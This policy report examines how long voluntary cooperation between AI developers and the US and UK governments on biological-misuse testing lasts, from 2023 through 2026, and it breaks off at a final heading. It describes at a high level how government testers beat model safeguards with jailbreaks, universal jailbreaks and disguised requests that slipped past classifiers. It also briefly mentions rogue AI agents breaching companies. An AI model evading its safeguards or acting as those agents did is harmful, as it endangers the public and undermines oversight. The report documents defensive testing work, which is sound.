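# How long single-issue cooperation between AI developers and governments lasts

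## What single-issue cooperation is and how its survival can be judged

Since 2023, AI developers (the companies that train general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) have worked with governments on a few specific dangers. The most prominent is that a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Developers and governments cooperate on such a danger even though they often disagree about other things, such as how far the law should regulate AI or what armed forces may do with it. How long this cooperation lasts depends partly on what counts as lasting.

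Single-issue cooperation is joint work between a company or industry and a government on one named risk, and it does not depend on agreement about anything else. Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab, new in 2026, is an example. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* reports that the government is putting in £100 million, and that OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million between them. The companies' share is in computing, credits for using their models, technical support and access to their most capable relevant systems rather than in cash. Google DeepMind, which competes with both, will join research projects. The lab will work on biological threats, starting with detecting outbreaks early and speeding up work on vaccines and treatments. This work does not require the parties to agree about copyright, export controls or military use.

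General regulation works differently, because it binds firms whether or not they agree. The European Union's AI Act covers many risks at once and applies to every company that offers a covered model in the EU. A procurement contract is a purchase and lasts as long as the customer wants the product. The Pentagon buys AI tools this way, including the Maven Smart System, a data and targeting platform. When the Pentagon's AI office changed its name in November 2026, it promised that existing programmes and defence partnerships would continue without interruption, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026).

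Other agreements are broad voluntary pledges. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general). Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* lists its four commitments: internal controls on models, an internal team to oversee the controls, an outside assessment, and a board committee that receives the results. None of them names a particular risk or assigns the government a task.

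Real arrangements don't fit these categories neatly. The testing agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI signed with the US government in 2024 cover more than biology, so judging whether cooperation on biology survives means tracking that part of the agreements. Observers can tell whether cooperation is independent of the rest of the relationship only when the parties fall out.

### Why biological misuse came early

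Biological misuse became an early shared subject because AI developers and governments each had something the other could not get alone. Testing whether a model gives useful help with a weapon takes people who know how weapons programmes have worked and where amateurs get stuck. They have to write the questions and, which is harder, mark the answers. Developers had little of this expertise, and governments classify part of it. Governments, for their part, lacked access to unreleased models, which sit on the developers' own computers. Officials without a legal power to demand access need the developer's consent to test a model before release, and after release the people they worry about can try it too. Governments also had to build some of the testing skill from scratch. Steph Guerra, a biologist interviewed in RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), describes building up the federal capacity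 to evaluate AI models for national-security weaknesses at NIST, the US standards institute.

Misuse here means deliberate harm. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* distinguishes it from laboratory accidents and other inadvertent harm, and argues that assessments of AI have focused on misuse at the expense of inadvertent harm. Cooperation on misuse can therefore go well while the risk of biological accidents gets little attention.

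### Evaluations, early testing and safeguards

A misuse evaluation tests how far a model could help someone cause a specified harm. Evaluators typically divide the harm into stages, write questions or tasks for each stage, put them to the model and ask specialists to judge the answers. They want to measure "uplift", the extra help that a person gets from the model. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* defines uplift against what the user already knows. A research paper quoted in Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* sets a stricter baseline, which is how well people do with the internet alone. A model that only repeats what a search engine would find can therefore show uplift under the first definition but not under the second.

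DualChem, the test that FedScoop describes, concerns chemistry, but biological tests raise the same difficulties. Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests for AI models, developed DualChem with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that evaluates advanced models. (CAISI was the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, and in 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.) The test has 600 questions on "dual-use" chemistry, meaning work that could be used for good or harm. Scale ran about 30 leading models on it. They were generally right about half the time, and the best reached roughly 67 per cent. Even when a model recognised a question as potentially dual-use, it usually answered. The researchers had expected models to refuse more as the risk rose and the benefit fell, but they did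 not find that pattern.

Scale keeps the questions private because a widely circulated test can end up in the training data of developers' models. Even so, this kind of score measures the model's knowledge, not whether a novice could use the answers. Finding that out requires experiments on people.

Pre-deployment testing is testing by an outside body before a model's public release, while the developer can still retrain the model, add a filter or hold it back. CAISI has a role in the US government's framework for such testing, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. In Britain, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, does this testing.

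Safeguards are the measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, run classifiers that automatically sort text into dangerous and harmless, and watch for accounts that keep probing. An evaluator needs to test a model with its safeguards off to learn what it is capable of, and with them on to learn what an ordinary user could extract. Safeguards on the model are only one of several barriers. According to Hindustan Times, RAND recommends combining restricted access with screening of precursor materials, detection of misuse, and deterrence and response.

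### Four measures of survival

Scholars of international organisations have already faced the problem of defining survival. Many of their datasets recorded only that a body existed. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, counted an international economic organisation as alive only if it met at least once a year and made some progress towards its stated aims. By that standard, about 52 per cent of her sample, which runs from 1950, were alive and about 10 per cent were dead. Nearly 38 per cent were what she calls zombies, which kept their offices open and held meetings but achieved little. A test of legal existence would have counted the zombies as survivors.

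Cooperation with AI developers needs a finer division than hers, because testers can be busy all year and still see nothing that matters. There are four things to measure separately:

1. whether the agreement is in force;
2. how much work the parties do under it;
3. how good the access is, meaning how early the testers get the model, which version they get, and for how long;
4. whether the findings change anything.

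Whether an agreement is in force is the easiest of these to check but the least informative. For the amount of work, Gray (2026), in *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality*, sensibly suggests comparing a body's meetings and activities with its own past rather than with an ideal. This is hard to do when the body works in secret. According to a November 2026 Associated Press report in La Nación, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, CAISI had no permanent head and a budget of $10 million a year (about an eighth of its British counterpart's), and it had stopped releasing its research. This is a bad sign, but it does not prove that testing has stopped, because evaluators can give their results to a developer privately.

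Access deserves its own measure because a poor test can look exactly like a good one from outside. Two days with a fully safeguarded model will tell an evaluator much less than a month with a version that has the safeguards removed. What the testers can observe matters as well. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on AI evaluation, told the Associated Press that checking only an agent's final answer can miss a serious mistake along the way, so the tester needs the full record of its steps. (An agent is a model that carries out tasks by itself.)

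Another measure is whether findings change anything. The same Associated Press report offers a comparison with cars. US government researchers crash them, publish the data and set safety standards, so a bad result can inform a standard. In a voluntary arrangement, a bad result may lead to no further action. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*, argues for clear triggers for action before a crisis because voluntary safeguards are not enough. A test that finds nothing wrong should change nothing, so this measure applies only to tests that found a problem, and outsiders often cannot tell which those were.

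These measures can diverge widely, as a hypothetical case shows. Suppose a developer and a government institute sign a five-year agreement to test every major model for biological misuse. In the first year, the institute tests all three of the developer's models. It gets a version of each without safeguards for six weeks before release, and when it finds a gap in a classifier, the developer closes it before launch. By the fourth year, the developer releases five models a year and the institute tests only one. It receives that model four days before launch, with the safeguards on, and loses access after two days. Its report arrives after the model is public, and nobody at the company acts on it. The agreement is still in force, but by the other three measures the cooperation has nearly ended.

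The reverse can happen too. Two technical teams may go on exchanging models and results for months after the paper agreement has lapsed.

### How arrangements end, and what tests them

An arrangement can come to any of six outcomes:

- Ended on completion: the parties finish the task and stop.
- Abandoned unfinished: they stop while the risk remains.
- Dormant: the arrangement still exists on paper but does little or nothing.
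- Continued unchanged: the same parties go on working on the same risk.
- Continued through goal succession: the organisation adopts a new goal once its first is met or no longer relevant.
- Turned into law: a legal duty replaces the voluntary practice.

These categories don't measure success. An arrangement that ends on completion can be a complete success, and one that continues unchanged may be one of Gray's zombies. Dormancy can also be useful. Gray points out that a stagnant body that keeps meeting can preserve legal authority and institutional memory, and so adapt when politics shifts. The Arab Maghreb Union, a North African economic organisation, met in full in 2012 for the first time in eighteen years.

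The standard case of goal succession is an American charity rather than a partnership with government. The National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, now the March of Dimes, paid for the research that produced the Salk polio vaccine. After the vaccine succeeded in 1955, the foundation had to decide whether to close. According to *Marching to a Different Mission* (Baghdady and Maddock 2008), it broadened its programme in 1958 to arthritis, birth defects and other conditions, but the public did not respond well. Donations rose in 1965, for the first time in a decade, only after the foundation narrowed its work to birth defects.

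Single-issue cooperation on AI could plausibly be converted into law. The White House Accord says its steps might become laws or regulations, and *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) devotes an appendix to legislative proposals on biosecurity and AI.

Three kinds of shock strain an arrangement, and they are easy to confuse because each can lead to less money and fewer meetings. One is that the risk recedes. Winding down may then be the right response, but supporters can leave before the work is done. For example, donations to the polio foundation began to fall right after the vaccine succeeded, and by 1959 its chapters in half the states were insolvent and owed hospitals about $7 million for the care of polio patients.

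Attention can also move to a different risk while the original one remains. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities in August 2026, weeks after rogue AI agents had breached companies. The framework doesn't make biological misuse less dangerous, but if the same few evaluators must now test for both risks, biological testing may get less of their time without anyone deciding that it should.

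The remaining shock is a disagreement over another issue. A government in dispute with a developer over a military contract might stop testing that developer's models for biological risks, or the developer might withhold them. This is called issue linkage, which means making cooperation on one issue depend on conduct in another. Such a dispute can quickly end the agreement itself, whereas a shift of attention would tend to gradually reduce the amount of work and the quality of access while the agreement stays in force.

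### What a record that begins in 2023 can show

The AI arrangements are too young to show how durable such cooperation is. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018), in *Death of international organizations*, traced 561 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1815 and 2005 and found that 218 had ceased to exist by 2015. Only 47, about 8 per cent of the 561, ended within ten years of their founding. Nearly all of them lasted at least three years, so an AI arrangement that is still running after three years has not shown unusual durability. The organisations that ended had lasted 23 years on average, but she warns that this is not a life expectancy, because most of the 561 still exist and nobody knows how long they will last. She also counts an organisation as having ended through disuse only after more than ten years without activity, and by that standard no AI arrangement could be counted as having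 ended this way before 2033.

The comparison is rough. The organisations she studied have treaties or similar founding agreements, permanent offices and at least three member states, whereas an AI testing agreement may involve just one company and one agency. She also finds that bodies with a narrow purpose survive less well than those with a broad one, and single-issue cooperation is narrow by design. AI arrangements could well fail sooner than those organisations did.

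The AI cases also involve the same handful of companies and two main governments, so they are not independent of one another. One political decision in Washington can alter several of them at once. Nor have they been tested by every kind of shock yet. Attention has moved and parties have quarrelled, but the biological risk has not receded, and the British government justifies its new lab by arguing that more capable AI systems are adding to that risk. Evidence of what partners do once a danger has passed has to come from older partnerships between government and industry.

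## How the US government and AI developers test models for biological misuse

American cooperation on biological misuse took shape in 2024. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had led to the creation of the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI. The order had also asked the Energy Department's national laboratories to help evaluate advanced models, including their biological capabilities. Both the institute and the laboratories needed the developers' models, which the developers agreed to supply.

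### The agreements of August 2024

On 29 August 2024 the U.S. AI Safety Institute announced separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each memorandum sets up a framework for the institute to receive the company's major new models before and after public release. The parties also agreed to do joint research on how to evaluate capabilities and risks and how to reduce those risks. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

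This testing is voluntary. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the memoranda as not legally binding, so a company that withheld a model would break its agreement without breaking the law. NIST also mentions no duty for companies to act on the institute's suggestions.

The companies had already made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden administration, and NIST presents the testing as building on them. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) notes that the agreements came amid a growing push to regulate catastrophic AI risks, including a controversial bill in California. That push gave the companies a reason to show that voluntary testing could work, though it may not be why they signed.

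NIST's announcement summarises the memoranda but does not reproduce them. It leaves out how long before a release access begins, what makes a model "major", whether the testers get a version without safeguards, who decides on publication and how a party can withdraw. Without these terms, an outsider can't tell a breach from a permitted exception. If a company released a model that the institute had never seen, it might have broken the agreement, or the model might not have counted as major.

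### The Los Alamos project

Seven weeks before the memoranda, OpenAI (2024) announced a narrower project with Los Alamos National Laboratory, an Energy Department laboratory. The project would measure whether GPT-4o, which handles images and speech as well as text, helps people do biology lab work. OpenAI's earlier tests had used written tasks and answers, which it acknowledged miss much of the skill that lab work requires. A model that can interpret camera images and talk a novice through a problem might supply some of that skill.

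The plan was to measure how much GPT-4o improved people's completion rate and accuracy on a safe protocol of standard laboratory tasks. Possible tasks included growing cells, separating them in a centrifuge and introducing foreign genetic material into a host organism. The tasks stood in for more complex work that could be misused. OpenAI wrote that both experts and novices would take part, whereas Los Alamos National Laboratory described the experiment as a test of experts' abilities. The difference matters because much of the worry about misuse concerns people without training, and a study of experts would provide little evidence about them.

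The announcements describe a study still to be done. Five months later, in December 2024, the US institute still had no laboratory data showing that models help people with relevant tasks, according to the technical report on OpenAI's o1 model by US AISI and UK AISI (2024). Partly for that reason, it remained uncertain how o1's abilities in biology translated into real-world risk.

### An evaluation, step by step

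In late 2024, the US and British institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October, and o1, released on 5 December. Each institute ran its own tests, and the two compared methods and findings. The models are now long out of date, but the tests still show how an evaluation works because the institutes published their methods in unusual detail.

The developer first gives the testers access to a version of the model for a limited period before release. The early version of o1 they received lacked some of the safeguards planned for the public release and had trouble using software tools and formatting its output. The testers wrote workarounds but warned that a version better at using tools might score higher on many of the tests.

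Staff from the two institutes do most of the testing. Specialists at the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security also helped the US institute with the biology part of the o1 test, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. Agencies provide such help more widely through a taskforce called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which the US institute set up in November 2024 and chairs. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health among its first members. The Department of Energy brought in ten of its national laboratories, including Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, whose announcement refers to "critical safety and security concerns" (PNNL (2024)). By May 2026 the taskforce had participants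 from more than ten agencies.

TRAINS members lend their expertise and equipment, develop tests together and carry out joint risk assessments and red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers. This lets people with classified knowledge of weapons contribute to tests of commercial models. NIST does not explain how the taskforce protects that knowledge. Specialists with security clearance could write questions or mark answers and share only the score, though this is a guess. If so, the developer can't fully check the result.

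The testers first try the model on a separate set of practice tasks and read the results by hand, looking for faults in their own set-up that make the model seem weaker than it is. They correct these faults and then run the full test. With o1, some faults were still present in the full run, so the testers went back to the practice tasks, made more corrections and ran everything again.

For biology, the US institute used LAB-Bench, a public set of 1,967 multiple-choice questions in eight categories. Unlike most such sets, LAB-Bench is meant to test practical research skills rather than textbook knowledge, and PhD-level experts had answered questions from it for comparison. The institute used 1,166 questions from five of the categories. The experts could use outside tools in two of those categories, so the institute gave the models a programming environment with biology software for the same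 two.

The experts could skip questions, but the institute made the models answer every one. To make the comparison fairer, the institute credited the experts with the average score from random guessing on each question they skipped. Suppose an expert faces 100 four-option questions, gets 70 right, gets 10 wrong and skips 20. Guessing would get about five of the skipped questions right, so the expert scores 75 per cent.

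The testers give the developer their initial findings before the model's release, and the public learns of them afterward. The report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out four weeks after the model, and NIST's summary of the o1 test came out 13 days after o1. In both cases the British institute withheld its findings on biology, so all public information about the biological results comes from the American testers.

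### What the 2024 tests found

The table compares both models with the human experts. The Claude results come from the US AISI and UK AISI (2024) technical report on that model, and the o1 results come from the later report.

| Question set | Questions | Subject | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqQA (with tools) | 600 | Reading and manipulating DNA and protein sequences | Slightly better than experts | Weaker, but close |
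| CloningScenarios (with tools) | 33 | Multi-step work with recombinant DNA | Significantly weaker | Weaker |
| ProtocolQA | 108 | Understanding and troubleshooting laboratory protocols | Significantly weaker | Weaker |
| FigQA | 181 | Interpreting figures in research papers | Significantly weaker | Weaker |
| TableQA | 244 | Interpreting tables in research papers | Similar | Similar |

The institute considered the first three question sets the most relevant to biological risk. They differ greatly in size, so scores on the smaller sets are less precise. For a model that gets half its answers right, the standard error (a measure of how far the score might shift with a different sample of questions) would be about 2 percentage points on 600 questions but about 9 on 33.

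The results also depended on the test set-up. Claude scored below the experts on sequence questions without tools and slightly above them with tools. Tools made no clear difference to its cloning score. On cloning questions, o1 scored below the experts when it answered once, but it matched them when the testers asked each question 20 times and took the most frequent answer. The institute did not repeat this on the 600 sequence questions because of the cost. A test that allows one attempt may therefore underestimate how much a model could help a user who tries many times.

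Multiple-choice questions can overstate a model's ability, since it may find the right answer by ruling out the wrong ones. To check, the institute rewrote 200 of the sequence questions so that o1 had to produce the answer itself. Scores fell in four of the five groups of questions. Strict marking caused some of the drop, because many of o1's wrong answers were off by one, such as 380 instead of 379.

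The government learned little about biological weapons from these tests, and the institutes were open about that. They warned readers not to treat the results as evidence of whether either model was safe to release. The published biology questions covered ordinary research skills, and the US institute wrote in the Claude report that it had not tested help with plainly dangerous activities or knowledge of biological weapons. LAB-Bench is also public, so the companies could have run the same questions themselves. A later Anthropic system card, the document in which a developer describes a new model and its safety tests, lists a subset of LAB-Bench among the company's own tests. The government's special contribution would have to come from tests that draw on restricted expertise, and it has the most reason to keep those tests secret.

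The Claude test also covered safeguards. Both institutes tried jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse. The US institute got past the built-in safeguards in most cases with publicly available jailbreaks, and the British institute could get past them routinely. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes this as consistent with earlier research on other AI systems and notes that developers have other ways to prevent misuse. Anthropic had the findings before it released the model. NIST's summary doesn't mention any change the company made in response.

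### Fixes that followed testing in 2025

On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of their work with CAISI and UK AISI, providing evidence that government testing had an effect. By then the testers had moved from measuring finished models shortly before launch to attacking safeguards that the companies were still building.

*Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how UK AISI began trying to get past OpenAI's biological safeguards in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer, in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI gave the testers prototypes of its safeguards, its internal policy on biological misuse and "helpful-only" versions of its models, with certain guardrails removed. It also let them read the reasoning of the models that monitor users' conversations. At times OpenAI switched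 off individual protections so that the testers could examine the others separately.

The two teams met about once a week. UK AISI attacked the prototypes, OpenAI strengthened them, and UK AISI attacked again. The testers looked for universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests, and sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI responded by changing the product, correcting its policy enforcement, and further training some classifiers. OpenAI says that by the end, UK AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger. Universal jailbreaks were still possible, but developing one took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary user before they succeeded.

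British testing led to all of these biological fixes. OpenAI writes that CAISI had been evaluating its models' chemical and biological capabilities for more than a year, but the fix it credits to CAISI was for computer security. In July 2025 CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent. Combined with another kind of attack, they could have let an attacker take over the computer systems the agent was using. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. This example shows that the American partnership could produce quick results, but not that it did so for biology.

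Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) credits both institutes with finding weaknesses in the company's classifiers. They tested several versions, including before the release of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Most of the weaknesses were ways to hide a harmful request from the classifiers by disguising it or surrounding it with misleading context. Anthropic writes that it patched some of these, but restructured its safeguards in response to one universal jailbreak because a patch would have left them open to similar attacks.

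Anthropic's account does not mention biology, but it is reasonable to infer the connection because the company's later system cards list real-time classifiers among its protections against chemical and biological weapons.

Both accounts come from companies that benefit from looking careful, and the governments added little information. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) is a short notice that credits CAISI's work with "concrete security improvements" and refers readers to the companies' posts. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* does much the same. Both agencies endorsed the accounts, so the companies are unlikely to have fabricated them, but the companies chose which weaknesses to describe, and neither listed findings it decided not to act on.

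### Outside biological testing in the 2026 system cards

Two earlier Anthropic system cards list "ASL-4 red teaming with the CAISI" among their biological results. (ASL-4 is one of the company's AI Safety Levels, a scale of increasingly strict protections.) CAISI was therefore still testing at least some of Anthropic's models for biological risk after its name changed in June 2025.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, lists UK AISI in its contents under cybersecurity and alignment (whether the model behaves as its developer intends), but no heading in the biology part mentions a government body. The outside help described there came from private organisations. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, worked with the firms Deloitte and Signature Science on long virology tasks. Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, supplied two tests that involve designing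 genetic sequences or predicting what they do.

Anthropic says it tested Opus 5 more lightly because it had judged that the model did not go beyond Claude Mythos 5, an earlier model. It ran only automated tests, with no expert red-teaming or trials with human participants. This is a sensible way to ration specialists' time. CAISI's absence from one card is weak evidence that the partnership had declined, since CAISI can report privately.

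The card's results show why the choice of test matters more than it did in 2024. Opus 5 scored 0.59 on a set of virology questions with images, where human experts averaged 0.221. It did about as well as Mythos 5 or slightly better across the automated biology tests. Anthropic still concluded that Mythos 5 was stronger in biology, partly because of a small experiment in which a model had 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins that would bind to one target but not to a near-identical one. Mythos 5 produced all 30. An early version of Opus 5 tried twice, producing 17 unranked designs the first time and none the second. Three runs are limited evidence, but an outside tester with a few days' access and a set of questions would have missed the difference.

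By September 2026, a statement that a government "tested the model" meant little unless it specified the configuration. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as one model released with two levels of safeguards. Fable 5.1, the version for general use, has additional safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity.

### What each side gains and pays

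OpenAI and Anthropic both value the governments' knowledge of national security, and OpenAI calls the testers' technical expertise "critical" to the work. Schwartz argues in *Will OpenAI sharing future AI models early with the government* that a government stamp of approval would also help people trust OpenAI's models, and that the company would not want a competitor to get one first. He also warns that OpenAI could use its closeness to government to shape rules in its own favour.

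In return, the developer gives up staff time and secrecy. OpenAI built special configurations for UK AISI, and Anthropic was in daily contact with the testers during critical phases. Both companies shared details of their safeguards that would be very useful to an attacker if they leaked. If testers find a weakness just before launch, the developer could also have to choose between delaying the model and releasing it anyway.

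Governments see what models can do before the public does, and their staff learn by working on real systems. UK AISI says its work is meant to help governments understand AI's risks and to help developers make their systems more secure. Testing takes up the time of a small number of specialists, some of whom other agencies also need. A government also lends its name to products it has only partly examined. For this reason, the 2024 reports carry long disclaimers, but a company's customers are more likely to hear that the government tested a model than to read the disclaimers.

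### The developer's control over access

A fair objection to voluntary arrangements is that the developer chooses what to share and when. It can send an early version that performs poorly, allow too little time for a serious test, or decide that a model isn't novel enough to need outside experts. None of these requires bad faith. The version of o1 that the institutes tested had faults that OpenAI may not have intended, and Anthropic openly explained its reasoning on Opus 5. But in both cases the developer's decision limited what outsiders could find out.

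The developer can also decline to share a model before release. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to give Britain early access to Mythos 5.1, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

Defenders of the arrangement can reply that developers have their own reasons to give testers more access, because a company learns little about whether its safeguards work from testers who see only what the public sees. Anthropic makes this argument, writing that deeper access led testers to more sophisticated weaknesses and that sustained work uncovers more complex ones than a single evaluation does. The record from 2024 to 2025 supports it. In 2024 the institutes had a limited period with each model, and a year later they were testing unfinished safeguards with access to internal documents. The memoranda also provide for access after release, when a company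 can no longer offer testers a weaker model than the one its customers use.

This reply works well for weaknesses the developer wants to find, but less well for a finding that would delay a profitable model, where the company's and the government's interests may diverge. The developer also remains free to reduce the access again.

A legal duty could remove that freedom. OpenAI has called for federal legislation that would strengthen CAISI and have the US government lead the testing of the most advanced systems, arguing that no state can fully match federal expertise and resources. The company also stands to gain, since it hopes a federal law will make it easier to establish a single national regime for AI safety. To meet the objection, such a law would have to settle the terms missing from NIST's account of the 2024 memoranda, especially which version of a model the testers receive and how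 long they have it before release.

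## The US testing agreements under a new administration and new priorities

Anthropic and OpenAI had worked with the US government under their 2024 memoranda for less than five months when Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. Within a week he revoked Biden's executive order on AI, as Investing News' *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* reports. The memoranda outlasted the order, and so did the biological testing, judging by OpenAI's September 2025 account.

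### From AI Safety Institute to CAISI

On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that officials had used "censorship and regulations" in the name of national security, and promised that innovators would no longer face such limits. Investing News described the change as a sharp departure from Biden's approach, whereas FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* reported that the institute's main role was more or less unchanged. Lutnick changed the reasons for the institute's work more than the work itself, so both accounts can be right.

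CAISI would still make voluntary agreements with developers, evaluate their models, coordinate with other agencies and help industry write voluntary standards. Its new tasks included searching rival countries' models for backdoors (hidden ways into a system), tracking the use of foreign AI, and resisting foreign regulation that the administration considers burdensome to American companies.

Biosecurity remained one of the centre's priorities under the new administration. The centre's task is to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still included this wording in late November 2026. Biosecurity probably remained because the case for working on it never depended on the word "safety". An administration that suspects AI regulation is censorship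 can still want to know whether a model would help a terrorist make a pathogen.

The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 warned that AI could give malicious people new ways to make harmful pathogens. It asked CAISI to lead evaluations of advanced models for national-security risks, working with the developers and with agencies that understand cyberattacks and weapons. NIST later cited the plan as the source of CAISI's instruction to work with leading American developers. Two administrations that agreed on little else about AI had therefore both backed cooperation on biological misuse in writing.

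The second renaming, from CAISI to CAISSI, meant less than the first. It came after Trump ordered the executive branch in September 2026 to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", as Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports. The order gave the new term the same legal definition as the old one.

### The agreements of May 2026

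On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with three more developers: Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says CAISI had also renegotiated its existing partnerships to reflect Lutnick's directives and the Action Plan. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* identifies the renegotiated partnerships as the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

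NIST's announcement doesn't include the new terms or the date of the renegotiation, but outsiders can compare how NIST described the agreements in 2024 and in 2026.

| | August 2024 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Anthropic and OpenAI | Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI join them |
| Access | Major new models, before and after release | Models before and after release |
| Research | How to evaluate capabilities and risks, and how to reduce the risks | Capabilities and the security of AI |
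| Expected benefits | Safety improvements to the models | Voluntary product improvements, and a government that understands AI capabilities and international competition |
| Models without safeguards | Not mentioned | Developers frequently supply them |
| Classified testing | Not mentioned | Supported |
| British institute | Helps suggest improvements | Not mentioned |

Developers still volunteer their models, and government specialists still examine them and report back, often through the TRAINS taskforce.

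Two of the additions, classified testing and access to models without safeguards, could improve biological testing. The biology questions that the institute published in 2024 covered ordinary research skills and avoided weapons. In a classified setting, people who know how weapons programmes worked can ask about the steps that matter most, and a model without safeguards will try to answer. NIST says the agreements support classified testing, but not whether anyone has run a classified biological test.

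Interest in international competition could help sustain the agreements, because officials who stopped worrying about misuse would still want to know how American models compare with Chinese ones. It could also hurt the agreements, because the same small staff has to make those comparisons and may have less time for other work.

On paper, the arrangement was stronger in May 2026 than at any time since it began, with five developers taking part instead of two. Later that month the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the new agreements without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. But two people familiar with CAISI's work told Transformer in July that it was still testing advanced models.

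### More than 40 evaluations

NIST also announced in May that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that had not been released. That is about two a month if the count starts with the memoranda of August 2024.

The total is very weak evidence of how much biological testing CAISI has done. NIST doesn't divide it by risk, by developer, or by whether the test came before or after release, and doesn't define what counts as one evaluation. If CAISI tested one model for hacking, biology and chemistry, that might count as one evaluation or three. Forty evaluations could include thirty biological tests or just a few. Because the total is cumulative, it also wouldn't show whether CAISI had done most of its biological testing in 2024 and 2025 and very little since.

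### Cyber risk moves to the front

On 2 June 2026, four weeks after the May agreements, Trump signed an executive order that set up a separate process for one risk, hacking. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) describes how it works. A small group of national-security agencies builds a classified set of tests for advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models meet the threshold for "covered frontier models". The government then asks participating developers for access to each covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

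The White House finished the resulting framework by its August deadline. Stanciuc reports that the tests measure offensive hacking ability and that participation is voluntary for developers. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that officials did not disclose the document, the measures testers would use, or when companies would start. The document was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

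Secrecy makes the framework hard to judge, and the Federation of American Scientists also criticises its design. The NSA director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on developers' money, assess the standards first. It also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners.

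Even so, the framework sets a threshold for hacking, an official who decides when a model has crossed it, and a period of access. There is no public equivalent for biological misuse. Because the threshold measures hacking, a model that was unusually helpful to a bioweapons maker but mediocre at hacking would not qualify. Such models may be rare, since the strongest models tend to be strong in both fields. But the order does not call for biological testing during the 30-day access period.

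The change of emphasis is understandable. By August, AI agents had broken into real companies, while biological misuse had produced no comparable event. An agency can study a break-in, fix the weakness and test the next model for the same behaviour. Officials with few specialists will tend to assign them to the danger that has already caused harm, even if biological misuse could kill far more people.

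Biology remained in official documents. The four commitments in the White House Accord of September 2026 are general, but its call for internal controls lists biosecurity, along with cybersecurity and chemical threats, as an area that needs safeguards, according to Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026). The accord leaves those safeguards to the companies.

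### What outsiders can see of biological testing

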